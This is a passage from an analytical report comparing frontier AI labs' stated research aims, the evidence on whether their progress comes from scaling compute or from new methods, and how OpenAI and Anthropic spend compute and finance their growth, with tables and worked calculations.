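Others at Google gave a different impression that same week. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at a round table about Argon that the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Vihan Jain, who leads a DeepMind group for RSI and AI for science, wrote that the model was built into its own evolution, and that the cycle speeds up when a team starts asking for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips. In the November interview, Kavukcuoglu called RSI a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google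 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The statements don't quite contradict each other. By RSI, Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. This weak kind of recursion can help a great deal without changing the overall pace. He was also speaking six weeks later, after Google had released more Gemini 4 models. But he was discussing the same family of models as the October report, which attributed Argon's gains to money and chips. One of the explanations must be overstated, unless the cause changed within two months.

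The two statements may differ partly because they had different audiences. If Google disclosed dramatic acceleration in a safety report, it could have to add safeguards under its own framework, whereas a newspaper interview is a chance to show investors that it has caught up. The October report deserves more weight because it gives numbers that someone could later show to be wrong.

It also conflicts less with the finding about Anthropic than it seems to. A 30 percent speedup is at the bottom of METR's range, although the indexes differ. Amodei dates the industry's acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026, and an average that starts in April would dilute a change that began in July. The lab would need a few more months of data to tell a slow improvement from the start of a fast one.

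### Meta and xAI

In a July 2025 letter, "Personal Superintelligence", Mark Zuckerberg described Meta's aim as giving everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, probably through devices such as smart glasses. He contrasted this with companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He also wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves.

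This is a view about who should have superintelligence. Zuckerberg doesn't define it or explain what Meta knows about building it that others don't. Meta's method in 2025 was to buy talent and compute. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In August Meta divided that organisation into four groups, and in October it cut about 600 jobs there. Yann LeCun, whose research programme had been Meta's most distinctive, left soon afterwards. A new organisation may need rearranging, but two upheavals in five months make it hard to pursue a research idea that takes three years to test.

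Wired reported in July 2025 that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, offering one of them over a billion dollars, and that none had accepted. Several of its sources, all anonymous, found Meta's product plans uninspiring and expected the work to end up as AI filler for Facebook and Instagram. Meta did recruit many researchers from the leading labs that summer, and one of Thinking Machines' co-founders joined it a few months later. Still, the reports suggest that researchers had not learned from the letter what they would be working on.

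Meta has also changed its position on openness. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued for releasing model weights so that anyone could run and modify Meta's models. In the 2025 letter he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and in 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the new organisation's first model, without releasing the weights.

xAI has the grandest purpose of any lab. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe, and he argued that an AI with maximal curiosity would be safe because it would find humanity more interesting than a world without people. That is at least a theory of safety, though a weak one. People find many animals interesting and keep them in cages.

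xAI's stated purpose has had little visible effect on its research. The company is known for building data centres quickly. For Grok 4, in July 2025, it reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That was an unusually large share at the time, but it scaled up a method that OpenAI had introduced. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI. Musk's main argument for the merger was that data centres in orbit would soon be the cheapest source of compute. A month later he wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and was being rebuilt. By then most of his co-founders had left.

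Meta and xAI are also somewhat behind. *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, a Hindustan Times article that lists Grok's maker as SpaceXAI, gives scores on a benchmark that weights tasks in finance, coding, law and tax by each sector's share of the American economy. Argon scored 69 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 67, GPT-6 Astra 63, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max 58 and Grok 4.7 55. One benchmark is weak evidence, but neither company can claim that its looser aims have given it a lead.

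### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the shortage of chips

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the lab's goal was AGI. He said its problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. American export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones: twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Copying an existing design, as most Chinese companies did, would have kept that gap, so DeepSeek worked on new ones.

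The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (December 2024) presents the results. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for China that exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the standard one. Training a large model across thousands of chips requires constant exchange, so this slower speed was the main constraint. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage communication. They also used a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model has many specialist parts and uses only a few for each token. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 percent, for any one token. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek estimated its cost at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

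By Rumelt's standard this is the clearest strategy of any lab so far. Liang identified the critical difficulty and quantified it, and the engineering follows from that diagnosis. He also said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not build consumer applications for the time being, so it gave something up. DeepSeek leaves its goal of "AGI" as undefined as the other labs do, but its intermediate aim of getting more from each chip is concrete enough that it could clearly have missed it.

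A year later, in its V3.2 report, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model's world knowledge lagged behind that of the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. It planned to close the gap by scaling up pretraining. A shortage of chips gave DeepSeek a research direction, but with more chips it would apparently use many of them for scaling.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, describes its aim much as an American lab might. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts to assist them, and finally learns directly from the physical world and improves itself. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

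Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, was more sober in January 2026. He said American labs could devote enormous compute to next-generation research, while his team was stretched thin and spent most of its resources meeting delivery demands. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He left Alibaba two months later. A chip shortage evidently isn't enough to produce a lab like DeepSeek, since Alibaba had customers to serve and put them first.

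### The same programme in different words

Hassabis told Axios in May (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that "all the leading labs are quite focused" on recursive self-improvement, and the labs' own accounts support this. Pachocki's automated AI researcher, Clark's model that trains its successor, Brin's "track" and Wu's third stage all involve AI doing a growing share of the work of building AI. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and SSI signed a joint statement, reproduced in Clark's newsletter, saying that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories also ask the US government to support an international effort to pace that development.

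The labs also express similar reservations. OpenAI says its measurements "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), Amodei writes "if at all", and Kavukcuoglu promises that Google will keep human oversight. All three labs are using AI to speed up AI development, but none will say whether it would allow full RSI.

Meta differs from its rivals mostly in emphasis. OpenAI's third north star is a personal AGI for everyone, which would be hard to distinguish from a personal superintelligence. Zuckerberg contrasts Meta with companies that want to automate all work from the centre, a description that doesn't match OpenAI's stated aims, though it may fit how some rivals make money.

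| Lab | Aim it could miss | Reasoned route | Resources that follow | Something given up | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Good for defined tasks, thin on judgement | Heavy use of agents; split of compute undisclosed | Put mathematics second | Strong since 2017 |
| Anthropic | Rivals adopt its safety practices; no date | Scaling plus automated research | "Substantial fraction" of effort on AI risks, by its own account | First Claude held back; would pause if others did | Aim steady, early restraint weaker |
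| Google DeepMind | AGI, undefined | Scaling plus named inventions, "no recipe" | About half of effort on innovation in 2025, by Hassabis's account | Original AlphaFold team | Shifting towards Gemini |
| Meta | Superintelligence, undefined | Hire talent, buy compute | Very large | Open weights for Muse Spark | Weak |
| xAI | None | Build compute fastest | Large | Little visible | Weak; rebuilt in 2026 |
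| DeepSeek | Efficiency yes, AGI no | Clear, from diagnosis to design | Research on model design | Consumer products, as of 2024 | Strong through 2025 |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence, undefined | Three stages, the last barely explained | Mostly serving customers, by Lin's account | Little visible | Too early to say |

The entries on resources rely largely on the companies' own statements, and a lab that publishes a lot gives its critics more to fault. Anthropic and OpenAI look vague in places where xAI has published nothing.

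Apart from vocabulary, the labs' stated aims differ in two ways. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, while Kavukcuoglu's "priority zero" has no conditions. The labs also disagree about how much new invention progress requires. Anthropic believes that routine scaling and fixing, done mostly by Claude, can carry progress a long way, whereas Hassabis thinks somebody still has to solve continual learning and memory. If models keep improving at the 2026 rate while continual learning stays unsolved, Anthropic's account will look better, and half of Google DeepMind's effort will have been a hedge against scaling falling short.

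## Whether the gains come from scaling alone

The sources of past gains offer some evidence on whether Anthropic is right to trust routine scaling or Hassabis is right to want new inventions. Critics can fairly call the labs scaling companies if extra compute explains nearly all of the gains, but if new methods explain a good share, the labs have had research agendas all along, even if they say little about them.

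### Effective compute

Researchers split progress with a quantity called effective compute. Suppose an engineer trains one model by the methods of 2019 and another by the methods of 2025, and the two do equally well on the same tests although the second used a tenth of the compute. The newer methods are then ten times as efficient. Effective compute is that efficiency, $A$, multiplied by the compute a training run actually uses, $C$:

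$$C_{\text{eff}} = A \times C$$

It is the amount of compute the older methods would have needed to match the run.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured $A$ for small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took a published model recipe, covering such things as the network's design and the learning schedule, and a published body of training text. They then trained combinations of the two, with up to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations per run. Comparing losses made no sense when the training texts differed, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Over the six years, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, then

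$$A = 12.0 \times 3.7 \approx 44$$

and a 2025 run of $10^{19}$ operations did as well as a 2019 run of about $4.4 \times 10^{20}$. That works out at a gain of about 1.9 times a year. Most of it came from collecting, filtering and extracting text more cleverly. This is real research, though hardly the kind Sutskever misses.

Epoch AI's best-known estimate, from 2024, is higher. It drew on more than 200 language-model results going back to 2012 and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Labs were meanwhile raising the compute in their largest runs about fourfold a year, so effective compute grew about elevenfold. Scaling laws work on ratios, so the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

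$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 4 + \ln 2.8} \approx 0.57$$

Physical compute accounts for 57 percent of the gains and better methods for 43 percent. But Epoch AI's estimate of how long better methods take to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance ranges from five to fourteen months, so compute's share could be anywhere from about 45 to 70 percent. Even at 70 percent, the figure most favorable to the critics, better methods contributed nearly a third.

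### Why the split is blurry

Some methods bring large gains only at scale. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, the kind DeepSeek uses, might be only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of $10^{20}$ operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of $10^{25}$. A lab that tried it at the smaller size would probably shelve it, while one that tried it at the larger size, using 100,000 times the compute, would report a big algorithmic advance. The gain would require both the idea and the compute, and the formula has no way to divide it between them.

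This affects how to read Patel and Han, whose largest runs were about a ten-millionth the size of a $10^{26}$ run, so they could have missed much of what newer recipes do for a frontier model. It also counts somewhat against Sutskever's view that a lab can prove a new approach on a modest budget. Davidson thinks the distortion is small inside the companies, because they probably re-measure their efficiency every few months and compute does not grow much in between. He is guessing about private practice, and he asks the companies to publish the data that would test this.

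A second difficulty is that finding a better method also takes compute. Hoffmann and colleagues needed more than 400 training runs to correct the 2020 recipe. In the formula, $C$ counts only the run that produces the model, so gains from earlier experiments count as efficiency even though those experiments used compute.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper with Kaplan and others, announced that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and some had used far less. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in early 2023, used about $2 \times 10^{25}$. At fourfold growth a year, a frontier model three years later would have needed more than $10^{27}$, over ten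 times the threshold McCandlish gave.

Kaplan and McCandlish, who helped make scaling predictable, now say that the size of a training run is a poor guide to what the model can do. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in a single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he cannot see their figures, so their claims may not hold for OpenAI or Google.

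METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and reached a compatible conclusion about the cause. Its researchers spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff before publishing the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in compute as the reason. Compute was still growing, and presumably still helping, but its growth had not sped up, so the extra speed must have come from somewhere else.

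METR guesses that about 80 percent of the extra speed came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. That figure deserves much less confidence. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, and that some of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave those answers almost no weight.

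If METR is right about the cause, the disagreement over scaling is partly about what the word means. Pachocki calls automated research a form of scaling because the AI that finds better algorithms runs on chips. But if every gain that comes from using compute counts as scaling, no result could show that a lab does anything else. Scaling in the narrower sense, using more compute with much the same method, explains perhaps half of the progress up to 2023 and a smaller share of Anthropic's progress in 2026.

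A critic can accept all this and still object that a better-filtered corpus or a more efficient network only makes the same kind of model at lower cost. These measurements don't test whether a model can keep learning after release, the ability Sutton and Hassabis think is missing.

### What reinforcement learning added

The clearest evidence that method matters comes from models with nearly the same pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index, and 机器之心 gives the figures:

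| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the larger model and the better predictor, but o1, with a base no better than GPT-4o's, outscored it by more than five points, and o3 outscored it by twelve. Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, measured on different data from OpenAI's, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining.

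The shift to reasoning was a change of method, and it worked. But in October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued that its cheap gains were nearly exhausted.

Ord first separated two changes that reasoning models had introduced together, more RL during training and more inference, which means letting the finished model think for longer. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart for each, plotting the score on the AIME mathematics exam against compute on a logarithmic axis. The compute axes had their numbers removed, but each covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20 percent to 80, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66.

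The line for RL was therefore about half as steep. Because the axis is logarithmic, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so Ord estimated that going from 20 to 80 by RL alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. He checked this against a chart from the launch of o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute had raised a similar score from about 26 to 88. He also estimated that o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was also threefold on tests of programming and science.

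To bring in pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to make up for 100 times less training compute. A hundredfold increase was roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. That gave him these rates of exchange:

| Gain | By pretraining | By inference | By RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score from 20 to 80 percent | – | 100 times | 10,000 times |
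| One GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Scaling RL was still good value despite this poor return, because spending on it started from almost nothing. If pretraining cost 1 unit and RL cost 0.01 for o1 and 0.1 for o3, the tenfold increase in RL raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or only 9 percent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, as xAI reported for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11. Ord estimated that labs had already scaled RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that nobody could afford another millionfold increase.

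He concluded from this that labs would have to rely on inference, since he believed pretraining had stalled and RL was close to its limit. Inference makes a model more capable by giving it more time, which somebody has to pay for at every use. He therefore expected progress from compute to be slower than many people predicted, and transformative AI to arrive later.

The slope is fairly solid. The 10,000 figure is a round number, and the readings Ord gives imply something between 4,000 and 7,500, but the difference matters little. Exam scores also flatten near the top and bottom, so a straight line describes only the middle. The extrapolation is weaker because it assumes that labs would keep using the RL methods of 2024 and 2025. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar assumption about training recipes in 2020, and better recipes made their advice outdated within two years.

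Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that labs were relying so heavily on inference. In a comment there, a reader proposes checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of task the models can finish.

RL's contribution is hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up at about the time reasoning models arrived, but heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all came in within the same few months. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed the acceleration. The exception was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs had not been directing their RL at conditions like these. If so, RL mainly improves performance where labs direct it, which is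 close to Sutskever's complaint about generalization.

### Pretraining speeds up again

Ord's premise about pretraining proved wrong in 2026. Pachocki's figures were the first from a closed lab to contradict it, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka welcomed them in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). But they also show a long flat stretch. GPT-5.2, released at the end of 2025, was hardly a better predictor than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier, so in October 2025 an outsider had good reason to think pretraining had stalled.

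Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, and the lines meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times, which is wide, as expected with so few models after February 2026.

Compute alone is an unlikely explanation, since each further drop requires an ever larger multiple of it. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments and only in smaller part to automation, although he credits AI with meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. By contrast, METR guesses that automation deserves most of the credit at Anthropic. Both explanations may be right, because one concerns pretraining at OpenAI and the other overall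 capability at Anthropic.

The scaling law of 2020 offers a rough check on how strange the acceleration is. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a log-perplexity of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November 2026. With an exponent of 0.05, the improvement would take

$$\left(\frac{0.904}{0.761}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 31$$

times the effective compute. At Epoch AI's elevenfold a year, that is about 17 months' worth of growth, and OpenAI took 30. The exponent comes from web text and ignores the floor beneath the loss, so the true multiple could be a good deal larger. Still, the calculation suggests that the whole period was not wildly fast. What stands out is that most of the fall came in its last nine months. A lab that put its effort into reasoning for two years, and then released the results of its accumulated pretraining work one after another, would produce a curve like this. The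 factor of seven would then partly reflect how slow the earlier years were.

Part of the bend could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, since OpenAI used a small body of held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each longer token is harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the later fall look sharper. All the data is OpenAI's own code, so a lab that trained on more code would look better on this test than on general text.

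Two other companies have since published figures that make a pure artefact less likely. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's losses, on different data, fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. They fell by about 0.02 a year before April and 0.04 a year after it, so Anthropic's pretraining progress has sped up by a factor closer to two than seven. Even that factor may be slightly too high, because an internal model can enter the chart months before a released model of the same quality would.

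METR leaves open how much the acceleration matters. The capabilities index has not sped up by nearly the same factor, so a given drop in loss does not produce a fixed gain in ability. Kaplan adds that developers can change the loss without changing the finished model much, for instance by adjusting how they lower the learning rate at the end of a run. Pachocki, by contrast, expects smaller drops in perplexity to go with larger gains in intelligence as models approach the unknown floor. If he is right, a curve that flattens again would not show that progress had slowed.

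### Abilities nobody aimed for

The scaling companies' best reply to the charge that they have no direction is that general training produces abilities they never planned. In 2026, mathematics became the main test of this. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year as one way to evaluate them. The groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki, who used to work in mathematics, describes seeing answers to questions that colleagues had long thought about appear one after another in a single chat thread.

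The results are real, and nobody could have trained a model on the answers, since no one had them. Pachocki also says that OpenAI does not put mathematics first. But the ability was at least partly planned. OpenAI used AIME scores to advertise its first reasoning model, and it had been training models to solve mathematical problems for at least two years by the time the open problems were solved.

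Pachocki was surprised by how suddenly the results came, and he treats them as latent in the better base model. Mowshowitz accepts his account of events but not the inference, because everything about these models improves over time and the lower loss may not have caused the jump. The model at 0.76 presumably also had newer RL. GPT-4.5 and o3 are the closest comparison, and they suggest that a better base model with little RL does worse than a weaker one with a lot of it.

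With earlier models, the research direction came more clearly out of scaling. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and it turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4 could make productive use of a chain of thought, and Pachocki says this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. A larger model did something unexpected, and people at the lab noticed and built a method around it. This is quite a good way to do science, but a lab that works this way cannot say in advance where its research will lead.

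OpenAI could settle much of the question about mathematics by giving the same RL training to base models at, say, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.76 and testing all three on the same open problems. If only the 0.76 model solved them, Pachocki's reading would have strong support. If the 0.80 model solved most of them too, the success would be due to methods that OpenAI designed for mathematics.

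## Whether spending and products follow the stated aims

OpenAI says automating AI research is its most urgent aim, and Anthropic is moving in the same direction with more stated reluctance. Research and customers compete for the same chips, so those statements can be checked against how each company divides its compute. Outsiders have had much better figures for Anthropic since it published its accounts in October 2026.

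### Where OpenAI's compute went in 2024

The best-known estimate for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI, which used documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists had seen. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (here, running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual spending on research compute at $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) spending, including training compute, at $5 billion.

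Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, the ones that produced the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5. Using satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, Epoch AI put its cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With values near the middle of those ranges, the run cost

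$$60{,}000 \times 120 \times 24 \times 2 \approx 346 \text{ million dollars}$$

All the final runs together came to about $500 million.

| OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Estimated spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| All other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

These figures are rough because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the inference line probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. If OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over three years rather than two, R&D was $6 billion and the final runs were 8 percent of R&D rather than 10 percent.

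Two smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the companies' share-offering documents and found that final runs took about 23 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. One would expect followers to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. Research chips also sit idle more often than chips in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computing than of the spending.

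The estimate counts against the view that the labs simply train bigger models, because about nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute went to other work. But that work includes scaling experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models as well as basic research, and nobody outside the company knows the proportions. The estimate would put a test of how to make the next GPT larger in the same category as a test of a replacement for the transformer.

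### Newer figures

A larger share of OpenAI's compute spending has since gone to serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split at roughly half R&D and half inference. Spending on R&D compute still grew, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI, but the cost of serving users must have grown severalfold.

Anthropic, by contrast, uses most of its compute for research and development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which examines the prospectus for the company's initial public offering (IPO). Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the last two rows below.

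| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The share spent on serving customers fell from at most 44 percent to at most 27 percent. Anthropic told investors that customer demand for compute had consistently exceeded its supply, and that it runs all its compute as "a single, shared resource". It could therefore have given customers more of the chips, but it kept about two thirds for itself. This is the best evidence so far that a frontier lab's resources follow its stated aim, although the two thirds also includes Anthropic staff using Claude for any purpose.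 A better model also sells better, so a company that cared only about revenue might have made a similar choice.

Figures for the other labs are less complete. Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta have wide ranges because outsiders don't know how much compute the parent companies allot to their AI labs. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. That makes sense if the chips would otherwise sit idle, but it fits poorly with xAI's original aim of understanding the universe.

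### The financing loop

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described how compute, research, products and revenue feed one another. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, calls this a "flywheel". With the timing added, it works like this:

1. The lab signs contracts for compute, often years before it will use the chips. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.
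2. Investors cover the early bills, because the revenue that the compute should bring in doesn't exist yet.
3. The lab uses the compute to develop a model that is visibly better than the last one.
4. Customers pay for the better model, and the growth in revenue persuades investors to put in more.
5. More customers and bigger experiments both need more compute, so the lab signs larger contracts.

Friar's evidence is that revenue follows compute. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue went from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both grew roughly tenfold, but that doesn't show which caused which, since a company with more customers also rents more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its gigawatts, about 17-fold over those two years, because newer chips do more per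 watt. Revenue per unit of computing power therefore fell by about 40 percent.

The loop affects research at its third step, because a lab needs gains that customers notice before its next bills are due. Richard Sutton's programme would be very hard to finance this way, since its early models would perform worse than today's. This fits Ilya Sutskever's point about predictable returns.

OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, but customers received GPT-6.2 less warmly in November. Annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI had meanwhile cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking. GPT-6.2 Astra predicted text far better than any model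 OpenAI sold a year earlier, so even a large gain in text prediction, the researchers' own measure, may not bring in money by the end of the quarter.

The suppliers also invest in their customers. When Anthropic went public, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a private placement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Some of the money a supplier invests comes back to it as orders. This makes compute easier to finance while investors are confident, but it also means that a loss of confidence in one company hurts the others. Chip companies' shares, for example, fell sharply after the report on OpenAI's revenue.

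The loop can't accelerate indefinitely either. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out would require dramatic changes in the economy.

### What the two companies owe and earn

Anthropic's figures come from its filings, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published its prospectus, so its figures come from executives' statements and leaks.

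| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13 billion |
| Recent revenue | $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion a year, annualised, in November 2026 |
| Recent or expected losses | Operating loss of $0.6 billion in the third quarter | Cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 |
| Reserves at the end of September 2026 | $131.8 billion | More than $130 billion |
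| Compute commitments | About $895 billion, including some other purchases | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |
| Share offering | Listed on November 19, 2026 | Confidential filing in June 2026, listing expected in 2027 |

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but about $72.4 billion of it came from notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. The operating loss for the half was $693 million, and Anthropic had its first operating profit in the second quarter.

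The compute commitments are a heavier burden. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of them within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It could pay that from its reserves, and the offering raised another $81.3 billion, but it can't do so for a decade unless revenue keeps growing fast. Published totals differ because they count different things. Reuters reported at least $518 billion in September, from an earlier confidential draft, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic would owe about 80 percent of the $518 billion whether or not it used the compute.

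OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, according to Financial Times figures in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, and its revenue is expected to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to The Information, as cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

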